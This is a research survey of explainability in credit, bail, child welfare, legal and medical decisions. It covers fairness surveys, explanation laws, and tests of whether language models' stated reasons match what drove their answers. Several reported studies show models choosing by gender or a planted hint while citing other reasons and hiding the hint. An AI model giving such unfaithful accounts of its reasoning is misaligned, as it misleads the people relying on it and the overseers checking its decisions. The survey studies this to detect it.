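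Because expert time had cost thousands of euros, Namazov and colleagues tested whether language models could replace Expert B. They gave the same 30 sets of extracts to Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Gemma 2, sometimes with examples of Expert B's decisions. Kappa with Expert B ranged from −0.23 to 0.40. The highest value, for Llama on sufficiency, had a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.71, so the agreement could be anywhere from almost none to a good deal. Agreement among several language models is no substitute for checking them against a lawyer, because the models can agree much more closely with one another than with the lawyer. After seeing examples with polished versions of Expert B's comments, Mixtral and Gemma reached a kappa of 0.87 with each other on sufficiency but only about 0.2 with Expert B.

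Other automatic measures can also give the wrong explanation a higher score. In *Vichara* (2026), one language model's explanations of Indian appeals received better automatic scores, but three practising advocates preferred another model's.

Ten cases are too few to estimate how often either method fails. If both methods succeeded 80% of the time, scores of seven and nine out of ten would be unsurprising, so the study does not show that MaRC's extracts are better than ISR's. Only Expert B judged the final extracts. All ten cases ended in a finding of a violation, so the study did not test whether the methods can explain a prediction of no violation. LEGAL-BERT can process at most 512 words or word fragments at a time, so the researchers had to split each case into pieces and combine the results. It was also an old model by 2026, and lawyers might judge extracts from a newer one differently.

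## Do explanations of credit, bail and child welfare scores give reasons people accept?

A doctor can accept a shadow on an X-ray as a reason for a diagnosis simply because it indicates disease. In credit, bail and child welfare, a sound reason must be predictive, meaning that it helps to forecast an outcome such as default or reoffending. It must also be permissible, meaning that the decision-maker may fairly and lawfully hold it against the person. A judge would have no right to use race, for example, even if it improved a forecast of reoffending.

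An impermissible reason may predict the outcome just as well on new data, so testing a model there does not reveal it. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) describes a lender whose underwriting used the standardised test scores of an applicant's incoming college class. Two advocacy groups argued that this was unfair to individuals. An applicant with a perfect repayment record could lose points because of her classmates' scores.

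An expert's approval also doesn't show that a reason is fair. Many credit officers would accept a patchy rent or employment record as a reason to refuse a loan, but the US Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that such records can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

### Which inputs people consider fair

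For *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues surveyed 576 Americans about COMPAS, the proprietary score that Rudin discussed. They recruited 196 through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk and 380 from a panel chosen to resemble the US population. Respondents were told that judges in Broward County, Florida, used a program to help decide who could go free on bail. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that it was fair to use each of ten kinds of information that COMPAS collects.

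The table gives the crowdworkers' answers, with 1 to 3 counted as unfair and 5 to 7 as fair. The panel put the inputs in a similar order but agreed less. Consensus is

$$1+\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\log p_i}{\log n}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of people who gave answer $i$, and $n$ is 3 (unfair, neutral and fair). It is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and 0 if the answers are evenly split.

| Information about the defendant | Fair | Unfair | Consensus |
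|---|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% | 0.78 |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% | 0.75 |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% | 0.28 |
| Stability of work and housing | 62% | 29% | 0.20 |
| Personality | 46% | 44% | 0.14 |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% | 0.15 |
| Safety of the neighbourhood | 30% | 64% | 0.25 |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% | 0.27 |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% | 0.29 |
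| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% | 0.29 |

Most of the crowdworkers considered five of the ten inputs unfair, although none of the five is race or sex. About two thirds of them would reject the arrests of a defendant's friends as a reason for a COMPAS score, even if the explanation citing those arrests were accurate.

To find out why, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked participants to rate each input on eight properties:

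- whether someone can assess it reliably
- whether it is relevant to the decision
- whether it is private
- whether the person can change it by choice
- whether it can cause the person to breach bail
- whether using it can cause a vicious cycle
- whether using it can harm legally protected groups
- whether belonging to such a group can cause it

Using friends' arrests in sentencing is an example of a vicious cycle. If people whose friends have criminal records get longer prison terms, more people end up with friends who have criminal records.

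Relevance mattered most to whether participants called an input fair. After adjustment for the other properties, each extra point of relevance multiplied the odds of a "fair" verdict by 2.47, which would raise the chance of that verdict from 50% to 71% for someone who was evenly divided. The odds ratios were 1.29 for causing a breach of bail, 1.27 for reliability and 1.18 for choice. Participants were less likely to call an input fair if they thought it was private (0.95) or likely to cause a vicious cycle (0.84).

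The two properties related to discrimination had no significant effect. Participants may still have cared about discrimination, since the survey did not ask about using race or sex directly, and someone worried about discrimination might also have rated the input as less relevant. More than 70% of each sample was white.

A simple classifier that used only a crowdworker's ratings of eight properties of an input, such as its relevance, predicted whether that person would call the input fair 88% of the time. Guessing the majority view of each input would have been right about 72% of the time. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people reason in similar ways from the properties to a judgement of fairness, and disagree mainly about which properties an input has, especially those concerning cause and effect. If so, better evidence about what causes people to breach bail could settle some disputes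 that look moral. But the same people rated both the properties and the fairness of each input, and someone who disliked an input might have called it both irrelevant and unfair for that reason alone.

The results may also be specific to the United States. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) reviewed 39 studies of this kind, 23 of which took place only there.

### Four ways to explain a reoffending score

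People can object to an unfair reason only if the explanation lets them see it. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, tested this with 160 American crowdworkers. They used the Broward County data to train a logistic regression model that predicts reoffending from race, age, severity of the charge, previous convictions and juvenile convictions. They trained one version on the raw data, which are biased against African-American defendants, and another on data altered to reduce the bias.

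Each participant judged six predictions from one version, all explained in the same style.

| Style | What the participant saw | Specific to the defendant? |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Plus and minus signs showing the weight of each feature | No |
| Demographic | For each feature, the share of past defendants in the same category who had the predicted outcome | No |
| Sensitivity | Changes to a single feature that would reverse the prediction | Yes |
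| Case-based | The share of identical past defendants who had the predicted outcome, or the most similar defendant if none was identical | Yes |

Race had little weight even in the raw version. Its coefficient was 0.177, which multiplies the odds of reoffending by $e^{0.177}$, or about 1.19. This raises a predicted risk of 50% to 54%, so race could reverse the prediction only for defendants very close to the dividing line. Dodge and colleagues found 23 such defendants and showed each participant two of them.

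Participants rated the predictions as less fair in these cases than in the others. The difference was larger with the two defendant-specific styles, and largest with the sensitivity style, which stated outright that the prediction would have been different if the defendant had been another race. But only the contrast between the sensitivity and influence styles was clearly significant.

The influence style was faithful, but a reader would have had to add up the weights to discover that race had decided the case. A faithful explanation can therefore leave an impermissible reason hard to notice. The sensitivity style is a counterfactual explanation. It shows whether the result would have changed if the defendant's race had been different, which is what matters most to a defendant who suspects discrimination.

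The results for the case-based style are harder to interpret, because it did not show that race had changed the prediction. All the cases in which race could reverse the prediction were also borderline, so participants may have objected to the weak evidence rather than to the effect of race. One complained that the model had compared a defendant with "only 22 other identical individuals", of whom barely more than half had reoffended. Participants rated this style the least fair overall, possibly because it showed how weak the evidence was, although the difference was only marginally significant.

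Participants' prior views affected their fairness ratings. About a third considered it fair or neutral to use race in predicting crime, and they did not rate the biased version as less fair than the corrected one. The sensitivity explanation lowered the ratings of those who already objected to using race. Explanations that described the whole model further raised the confidence of participants who trusted machine learning in general. These findings are tentative because each combination of style and version had only about 20 participants, and the sensitivity style's particular advantage for the biased version was statistically significant only when the analysis included prior views.

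### What confused child welfare screeners

Child welfare screeners decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with 19 screeners and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a risk score from 1 to 20. The score comes from a linear regression model trained on 461 features and reflects the likelihood that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. Teams of screeners spend five to ten minutes on a case, much of it weighing risk factors against protective ones.

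When three teams tried the score without an explanation, they often ignored it if it disagreed with their judgement. The researchers then built Sibyl, a tool that lists each feature's Shapley value for the case. Thirteen screeners used it to analyse up to seven cases each, completing 73 analyses in total. They found the list helpful in 91.8% of these, compared with 16.4% for a page where they could change the facts and see the new score.

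The model was linear, the kind Rudin prefers to black boxes, but its explanations still confused people. One participant saw that missing dates of birth for two parents had substantially lowered a child's risk score, and could not imagine how this was protective. The score fell only because missing dates went with fewer removals in the data, perhaps because the agency had less contact with those families. The label "protective" made the missing dates look like something that kept the child safe.

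Zytek and colleagues changed the display in response to such comments.

| Problem | Redesign |
|---|---|
| The list included hundreds of factors, many with almost no weight | Show the top ten, with an option to see more |
| A child's age appeared both as a number and as several yes-or-no age bands, with different contributions | Merge the related factors and add up their contributions |
| "Child has siblings: False" was hard to read | Write "Child does not have siblings" |
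| Screeners normally list risk and protective factors side by side | Offer the same layout |

Most of these changes make an explanation more plausible without making it less faithful. In a linear model, for instance, the contributions of the age bands can be summed exactly. Showing only ten factors is riskier, because the screener won't see an odd or impermissible factor in eleventh place without asking for the full list. None of the changes makes a missing date of birth a good reason for a score. Fixing this would require removing the feature from the model or finding out what it stands for.

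The screeners also rejected the researchers' proposal to show them similar past cases as explanations. They said that their field discourages decisions based on resemblance to earlier cases because this can lead to bias and self-fulfilling prophecies. Lawyers, by contrast, rely on precedent, so whether a type of explanation is acceptable depends on the profession as well as on the facts it cites.

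When the researchers asked what had affected their trust in the model, screeners mentioned in ten answers that a score had matched their intuition, and in only three that an explanation had. Others lost trust because the model had not accounted for something important. One wrote that a case belonged with the police rather than with child protection.

The study did not measure whether the screeners made better decisions, and it did not test the final redesign. It also paired real case descriptions with artificial data for the model's factors, so some of the discrepancies screeners noticed may not occur in practice.

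### Legal duties to explain

*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments on bail decisions, each with 200 participants, in which people wanted both human and AI decision-makers to justify their decisions. The law requires such justification in some fields, and its requirements for credit are among the most specific.

Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American lender that refuses credit must give specific, principal reasons. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The official commentary requires the lender to give the actual reasons even if the applicant may not see how they relate to creditworthiness, and uses the age of a car as an example. Lenders that follow the commentary in good faith have legal protection, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau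 (CFPB, 2014).

The rule puts faithfulness to the model before plausibility. If a bank refused an applicant because of how its model scored her postcode, it could not lawfully cite her debt and income instead, even if every credit officer found those reasons more sensible.

Even so, lenders have some freedom in choosing the principal reasons. For a points-based score, the commentary allows them to compare the applicant's points on each factor with either the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark or the average for all applicants. The following figures are hypothetical.

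| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 20 | 35 | 38 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 20 | 40 |

The applicant's largest shortfall depends on whom she is compared with. It is debt when she is compared with people near the pass mark (15 points, versus 5 for credit history), but credit history when she is compared with all applicants (25 points, versus 18 for debt). A notice giving either as the main reason would be accurate, but an officer whose main reason was debt would agree only with the notice that named debt.

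In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB took the position that using a complex algorithm for credit decisions does not excuse a lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular, it warned lenders against choosing a reason from a sample form if it did not reflect the real one. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, as its *Withdrawn Guidance* records, but this did not repeal the regulation itself.

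Changes to other parts of Regulation B may matter more for whether a reason is permissible. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that two organisations sued on 29 October 2026 over the CFPB's decision to remove or narrow three of the regulation's protections. The bureau's November 2025 proposal covered criteria that look neutral but have unequal effects, lenders that discourage applications, and special credit programmes, not the notice of reasons. With weaker protection against unequal effects, an applicant could learn from an accurate notice that her postcode had counted against her but have less chance of challenging its use.

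From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must tell customers when they use AI in decisions that affect them, show them all the data the AI used to deny a loan, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection. Seeing the data would help an applicant spot a wrong income figure, but not work out which item led to the denial.

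European law requires explanations to be both accurate and understandable. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles such a person to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. Providing a complex formula is not enough, but it may be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result, much as the sensitivity explanations did for defendants. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides what to disclose.

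This right under the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not help when a judge or screener uses a score as one consideration among several. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader in this respect because it covers decisions that people make on the basis of certain high-risk AI systems, including those for credit scoring. If such a decision significantly affects a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already gives her that right.

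The Act, as adopted in 2024, set Article 86 to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, including record-keeping. With such a delay, a person could have a right to an explanation before the bank had a duty to keep the records needed to check it.

Some legal scholars doubt that these rights will achieve much. In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) distinguish explaining a decision, by naming the main factors, from justifying it, by showing why it is right. They identify four purposes of giving reasons in law: improving decisions, helping people to contest them, respecting the people involved, and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. Much of the benefit arises because human decision-makers have to think more carefully when they must give reasons,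 but a post-hoc explanation has no such effect on a model. They conclude that explanations given to the people affected serve only to strengthen authority well, and may persuade people to accept decisions they ought to challenge.

Their argument is weaker where the people who build or buy the model know they will have to disclose its reasons. A lender has an incentive to leave classmates' test scores out of its model if it would be embarrassed to tell an applicant that those scores had counted against her. That incentive disappears if the explanation method can attribute the refusal to her debts instead.

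## Do the reasons that language models write match those of experts?

A language model that recommends refusing a loan can also give reasons, often in the words a credit officer would use. Such a self-explanation can be fluent and sensible even if the reasons had nothing to do with the recommendation because, unlike an attribution, it does not come from a fixed procedure for measuring what affected the output.

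The same problem arises when language models give scores instead of prose. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026), three language models compared pairs of database records and gave attribution scores for their answers, but none carried out a formal attribution method. Claude described a rule of thumb, ChatGPT-5 claimed to have used formal methods with nothing to confirm it, and Llama 3.1 named seven different methods for records in the same dataset.

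A language model's reasons can also contradict each other across answers. In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing*, Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave a small language model only a patient's sex and asked about the risk of type 2 diabetes. It wrote in one answer that women are at lower risk than men, and in another that men are generally at lower risk than women. A reader who saw only one answer would have little reason to doubt it.

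A model's written reasons are harder than a list of scores to compare with an expert's reasons. "Fever" and "a temperature of 39°C" share no words, so the overlap measures used for marked passages would count them as different reasons.

### Scoring written reasons against experts' criteria

In *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025) asked experts what good reasoning on a task should contain. They chose seven tasks from cosmology, psychology and medicine. The medical tasks were predicting sepsis, predicting cardiac arrest from a heart tracing, and identifying safe and unsafe areas in images of gallbladder surgery. For each task, a language model searched the literature and drafted a list of criteria, which experts then corrected and extended. One sepsis criterion is that being over 65 makes the disease progress faster and raises the risk of death.

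The ten experts left about 90% of the draft criteria unchanged. They may have approved items they would not have thought of themselves, so the lists are better evidence of what experts accept than of how they reason unprompted.

A language model then scores each explanation in four steps:

1. Split the explanation into claims that each state one fact, and merge any repeats.
2. Discard claims that the case data do not support or that do not help to explain the prediction. About 77% of claims survive.
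3. Group the remaining claims by the criterion they bear on. A claim can belong to several groups.
4. Give each group 1 if it fully captures its criterion, 0.5 if it does so partly, and 0 if it does not.

Each claim takes the highest score of any group it belongs to, or 0 if it belongs to none. The explanation's score is the average over all its claims, including the discarded ones:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{k\in K_i}s_k$$

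Here $n$ is the number of claims, $K_i$ is the set of criteria whose groups contain claim $i$, and $s_k$ is the score of criterion $k$'s group.

Suppose an explanation for a high risk of sepsis makes four claims: the patient has a fever, her heart is beating fast, she is 37, and she looks distressed. Fever and a fast heartbeat together meet a criterion that requires two abnormal signs, so each claim gets 1. Her age gets 0 because the age criterion is for people over 65, and the distress gets 0 because it is not in her record. The explanation's score is 2/4, or 0.5. If the explanation left out the fever, the fast heartbeat would only partly meet the criterion and would get 0.5, so the score would fall to 0.5/3, or 0.17.

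The measure works like precision. Irrelevant claims lower the score, but leaving out important criteria does not, so an explanation with a single well-matched claim scores 1.

Havaldar and colleagues tested six models available in January 2026, including GPT-5.2-Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives their scores when they only had to explain their answers.

| Task | Lowest model | Highest model | Average of six |
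|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in online comments | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Politeness | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Maps of matter in the universe | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Supernovae | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Gallbladder surgery | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Cardiac arrest | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Sepsis | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

The medical scores are the lowest, though some of the gap may come from the scoring. Medical experts who reviewed the sepsis results found that the scorer sometimes evaluated abnormal signs separately when it should have combined them. They also thought doctors reason more flexibly than the formal criteria allow. But they found real faults in the explanations, some of which treated risk factors for sepsis as signs of it. In surgery, some explanations described tissue that was not in the picture, or located the danger only by its position on the screen, which surgeons do not regard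 as evidence.

More elaborate prompts did not reliably help. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-5.2-Pro's surgery score from 0.54 to 0.63 but lowered GPT-5-mini's from 0.76 to 0.61.

Models that predicted better did not consistently give better reasons. On cardiac arrest, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest agreement with the criteria (0.68) but was right only 45% of the time, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.53 and was right 68% of the time. Within each task, most correlations between agreement and accuracy were weak or not statistically significant. With 100 cases per task, the study had an 86% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 but only a 52% chance of detecting one of 0.2, so a weak link remains possible. A strong link would be surprising, since a model can list all the right signs and still weigh them badly.

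A single explanation typically drew on three to five criteria. To find out whether the models kept returning to the same ones, Havaldar and colleagues calculated the entropy of the criteria used across each task,

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of uses that went to criterion $k$. Entropy is high when a model uses many criteria about equally and low when it repeats a few. It was lower for surgery and cardiac arrest than for emotion and politeness. A narrow set of reasons is worrying if the models overlook whatever is unusual about a patient, but sometimes the case offers nothing else. Surgeons noted, for example, that a lymph node they use as a landmark is not visible in every image.

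### Changing a fact and checking the reasons

A model can score highly on T-FIX by giving reasons that it never used. Researchers test for this by changing one fact in a case, such as a person's sex, and checking whether the answer changes and whether the stated reasons mention that fact. Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test, asking language models which of two people better fitted a description. The questions did not contain enough information to decide, so the researchers added weak evidence about each person. The models sometimes chose according to a social stereotype and gave the weak evidence as their reason.

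In a similar example from *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was 54, intelligent and compassionate, while candidate B was 26, enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. They asked the question 100 times, then swapped the candidates' genders and asked again.

| | A is a man, B is a woman | A is a woman, B is a man |
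|---|---|---|
| Chose A | 26% | 70% |
| Chose B | 74% | 30% |
| Explanation cited traits or skills | 85% | 83% |
| Explanation cited age | 62% | 72% |
| Explanation cited gender | 0% | 0% |

In one explanation, B was better because only B's description mentioned problem-solving. In another, after the swap, A had the advantage because a 54-year-old would have more experience. A recruiter might accept either reason, but could not tell from either one that the model usually chose the woman.

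Matton and colleagues turned this into a general measure. GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question, such as the candidates' ages, and rewrote the question with one concept changed or removed. The model under test answered each version 50 times. The effect of a concept is how far the changes moved the model's answers:

$$\text{effect}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{y}p_j(y)\log\frac{p_j(y)}{p(y)}$$

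Here $p(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to the original question, and $p_j(y)$ is its probability after the $j$th of $m$ changes. An effect of 0 means the changes did not alter the answer probabilities. For the nurses, the effect of swapping genders is 0.70 log(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 log(0.30/0.74) = 0.42, using natural logarithms, although no explanation mentioned gender. The faithfulness score is the correlation, across concepts, between a concept's effect and how often the explanations cite it.

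| Model | Social bias questions (90% interval) | Medical exam questions (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

With 30 questions of each type, the intervals are too wide to rank the models. The average also doesn't show what the explanations left out. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asked which was generally incompetent. The two GPT models almost always replied that they could not tell, and cited the ambiguity of the question. When the researchers removed any mention of the men's wealth, the question was at least as ambiguous, but both models often picked the man who had asked for help. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had made the models cautious about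 social groups, and that the explanations did not reveal this.

In one medical question, a young woman with signs of anorexia had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. It almost always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10.

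Newer commercial models have similar problems. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. Each step of a model's reasoning had to quote the words in the question that it relied on. Blanking out the words quoted for one step changed the answer only about 10% of the time. This is limited evidence that the reasoning was unfaithful, because a model that diagnoses a heart attack from any two of three signs will give the same answer after losing one of them, even if it used all three.

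Their results with hints are harder to excuse. They added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct, and the models chose that option 74 to 85% of the time. Claude acknowledged the hint in 51% of its explanations for those answers, and the other two models almost never did. The explanations that didn't acknowledge the hint gave medical reasons for an answer that, in most cases, the model would not have chosen without it.

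A model can also describe what change to a text would alter its answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) separately scores whether the edited text changes the model's answer and whether the edits overlap with the words people marked as reasons. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an audit of clinical answers, warns against treating this ability as the same thing as faithfulness, since a model may correctly cite the facts behind its diagnosis and still be unable to say what would make another diagnosis more appropriate. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) concludes that accuracy, consistency and consensus are all misleading indicators of faithfulness in clinical decision support.

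### Do the explanations help to predict the model?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, think these tests make self-explanations look worse than they are. Changing one fact at a time misses how facts combine, and a rewritten case can describe a medically impossible patient. They also expect that tricks such as planted hints will stop influencing newer models, which would leave tests that rely on those tricks with nothing to measure.

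They ask instead whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. A model answers a question about a real record, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Another language model then predicts the first model's answer for a second real record that differs in at most two features, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the net share of prediction errors that the explanation removes:

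$$\frac{\text{accuracy with}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of records, scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations contained some information about how it decided.

To test whether the explanations helped only because they contained sensible general reasoning about heart disease, Mayne and colleagues also collected explanations from other models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were more useful, even when the other model was stronger. This is the best evidence so far that self-explanations draw on information other models lack, and it counts against the view that models have no access to how they decide.

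Despite the average gain, between about 6% and 9% of the leading models' explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one dilemma, a self-driving car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Each model answered each question only once, so chance could account for a single reversal, but Claude Opus 4.5 did the same.

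Hidden prejudice does not seem to explain most of the failures. When the models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as likely if the two records differed in education, but no more likely if they differed in sex or race. Mayne and colleagues think the models mainly have trouble describing how they use the most relevant facts.

### Credit for writing reasons, and reasons people can act on

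Two position papers from 2026 set different standards for written reasons. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* is about language models that explain people's decisions, but its argument also applies to models' explanations of their own decisions. Suppose a model predicts that an officer will refuse a loan, and writes that the applicant's debt worried her. The model deserves credit for the prediction if she refuses, and for writing a good reason if her colleagues find it convincing. Neither success shows that the debt influenced her, because a system that predicted refusals from postcodes and then wrote a convincing reason for each one could do just as well.

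To show that they have explained the decision, the researchers would have to state exactly what they claim to explain, such as which items in the file the officer used. They would then need results that the postcode system could not also produce, for example on files that differ only in the debt. Their claim should cover only the tasks and people they tested. Mayne and colleagues' comparison with explanations by other models is a test of this kind, since it checks whether an outsider who knows only the answer could have written an equally informative explanation.

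Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that language models' explanations of their own answers may not be faithful, but they doubt the tests of faithfulness too. A model can give different answers to the same question, and removing a comma can change an answer, so if the answer changes when a test alters a fact, that does not always mean the fact mattered. They want researchers to pay more attention to whether an explanation helps a particular reader to act. A doctor may spot a false claim behind technical terms that impress a patient, so each group should judge explanations for its own purposes. Where people reasonably disagree, as they do about hate speech, an explanation should be able to match any of several valid answers.

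Afolabi and colleagues' results support judging answers separately for each group of readers. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated three language models' answers to 30 medical questions that people had posted online. The physicians rated ChatGPT's answers highest on accuracy, but the laypeople rated all three models about equally. Laypeople also had more trouble understanding the ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete.

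Herrewijnen and colleagues think nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so they do not offer usefulness as a substitute for faithfulness. They suggest using language models to put the output of more faithful methods into plain words, with checks for invented claims. Alternatively, language models could present the evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the choice to the doctor. This second use depends less on faithfulness, since the doctor can check in the patient's record whether the evidence is real and relevant. It would not help someone refused a loan, who needs to know what actually led the lender's model to reject her application.

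### Can a language model replace the expert judge?

T-FIX uses a language model for scoring because experts are slow and expensive. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe language models that check short explanations of why Netflix recommends a title. The models check hundreds of thousands of these a week, too many for a team of people to read. But language models used as judges are sensitive to the order and length of the answers they compare, and they tend to rate their own writing more highly.

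A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Netflix therefore collected about 900 explanations with human verdicts, including a written reason for each rejection, and measured how often the judge rejected the same explanations as people for the same reason. A second language model compared the reasons, and trained raters agreed with its comparisons 98.6% of the time. During the trials, the judge still needed people to rate about 300 new explanations each week to detect any decline, even though recommending films is a harmless task.

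The evidence from consequential fields is thinner and less encouraging. In the studies of human rights cases and intensive care, language models agreed poorly with lawyers and clinicians about individual explanations. T-FIX offers more support, but its checks were fairly lenient. Six doctoral students, all authors of the study, reviewed the judge's work on 35 explanations and gave its final scores an average accuracy of 0.92. Two students reviewed each explanation, and their agreement on these scores was only 0.41 by kappa, although kappa tends to be low when nearly all the verdicts are favourable. The students saw the judge's scores before giving their own opinions, which makes it easier to accept a score they would not have chosen.

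Experts in each field examined another 10 to 20 examples per task and largely agreed with the judge. In medicine, they did so only after the researchers revised the judge's instructions further. The cardiac experts found that its scores were often right but its reasoning was sometimes incomplete.

Havaldar and colleagues also repeated the scoring with two other judges on three of the tasks. They concluded that the results were robust, but the surgery scores suggest that they were not.

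| Explanations written by | Judge: GPT-5-mini | Judge: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Judge: Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Pro | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

GPT-5-mini ranked its own explanations first, but the Gemini judge also ranked them first, so this is not clear evidence of favouritism. The judges' disagreement about GPT-5.2-Pro is a larger problem, because one ranked it last of the six models, another second and the third first. A hospital that wanted the model whose reasons best matched its surgeons' would need surgeons to score a sample of explanations themselves to know which judge to rely on.

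## Why do explanations and human reasons differ in the same ways?

Lawyers, doctors and loan officers tend to find the same faults in explanations, although their fields have little in common. The faults recur because a method's explanation and a person's reasons often answer slightly different questions about the same case. Five sources of mismatch are common. The repair may be needed in the model, the explanation method or the human reasons used as the reference, depending on the source.

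| Source of the mismatch | A person's reason | What the explanation may report |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | She is in arrears and does not dispute the debt | Arrears |
| Correlated features | Low income | Postcode, or a share for each |
| Cause and prediction | Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous | Asthma lowers the risk |
| Units | The helicopter has no rotor blades | A few scattered pixels |
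| Selection | The one or two facts that set this case apart | A score for every feature |

### Rules with exceptions

Suppose a bank refuses any applicant in arrears unless the applicant disputes the debt. One applicant is in arrears and does not dispute the debt, so the bank refuses her. A lawyer would cite both conditions, because the refusal would be wrong if either were not met.

Shapley values may credit both conditions or only one. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) describes a version in which an absent feature takes its value from a chosen baseline case. Here the baseline is another applicant whom the bank would accept. A refusal counts as 1 and an acceptance as 0.

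| Baseline applicant | Credit for arrears | Credit for having no dispute |
|---|---|---|
| No arrears, no dispute | 1 | 0 |
| No arrears, a dispute | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Arrears, a dispute | 0 | 1 |

With the first baseline, adding arrears always moves the output from 0 to 1. Having no dispute gets no credit, because the baseline applicant has no dispute either. With the second, adding arrears and removing the dispute have no effect until both are done, so whichever comes second gets all the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives each half. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe fixed baselines as efficient but highly sensitive to the choice of baseline.

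Averaging over past applicants avoids choosing a single baseline, but it gives the exception almost no weight in the explanation. If 10% of applicants are in arrears and, independently, 5% have a dispute, arrears gets 97% of the credit and having no dispute gets 3%. Most applicants have no dispute, so learning that this one has none barely changes the expected output. The rarer an exception is, the less credit its absence gets, even if that absence is legally essential.

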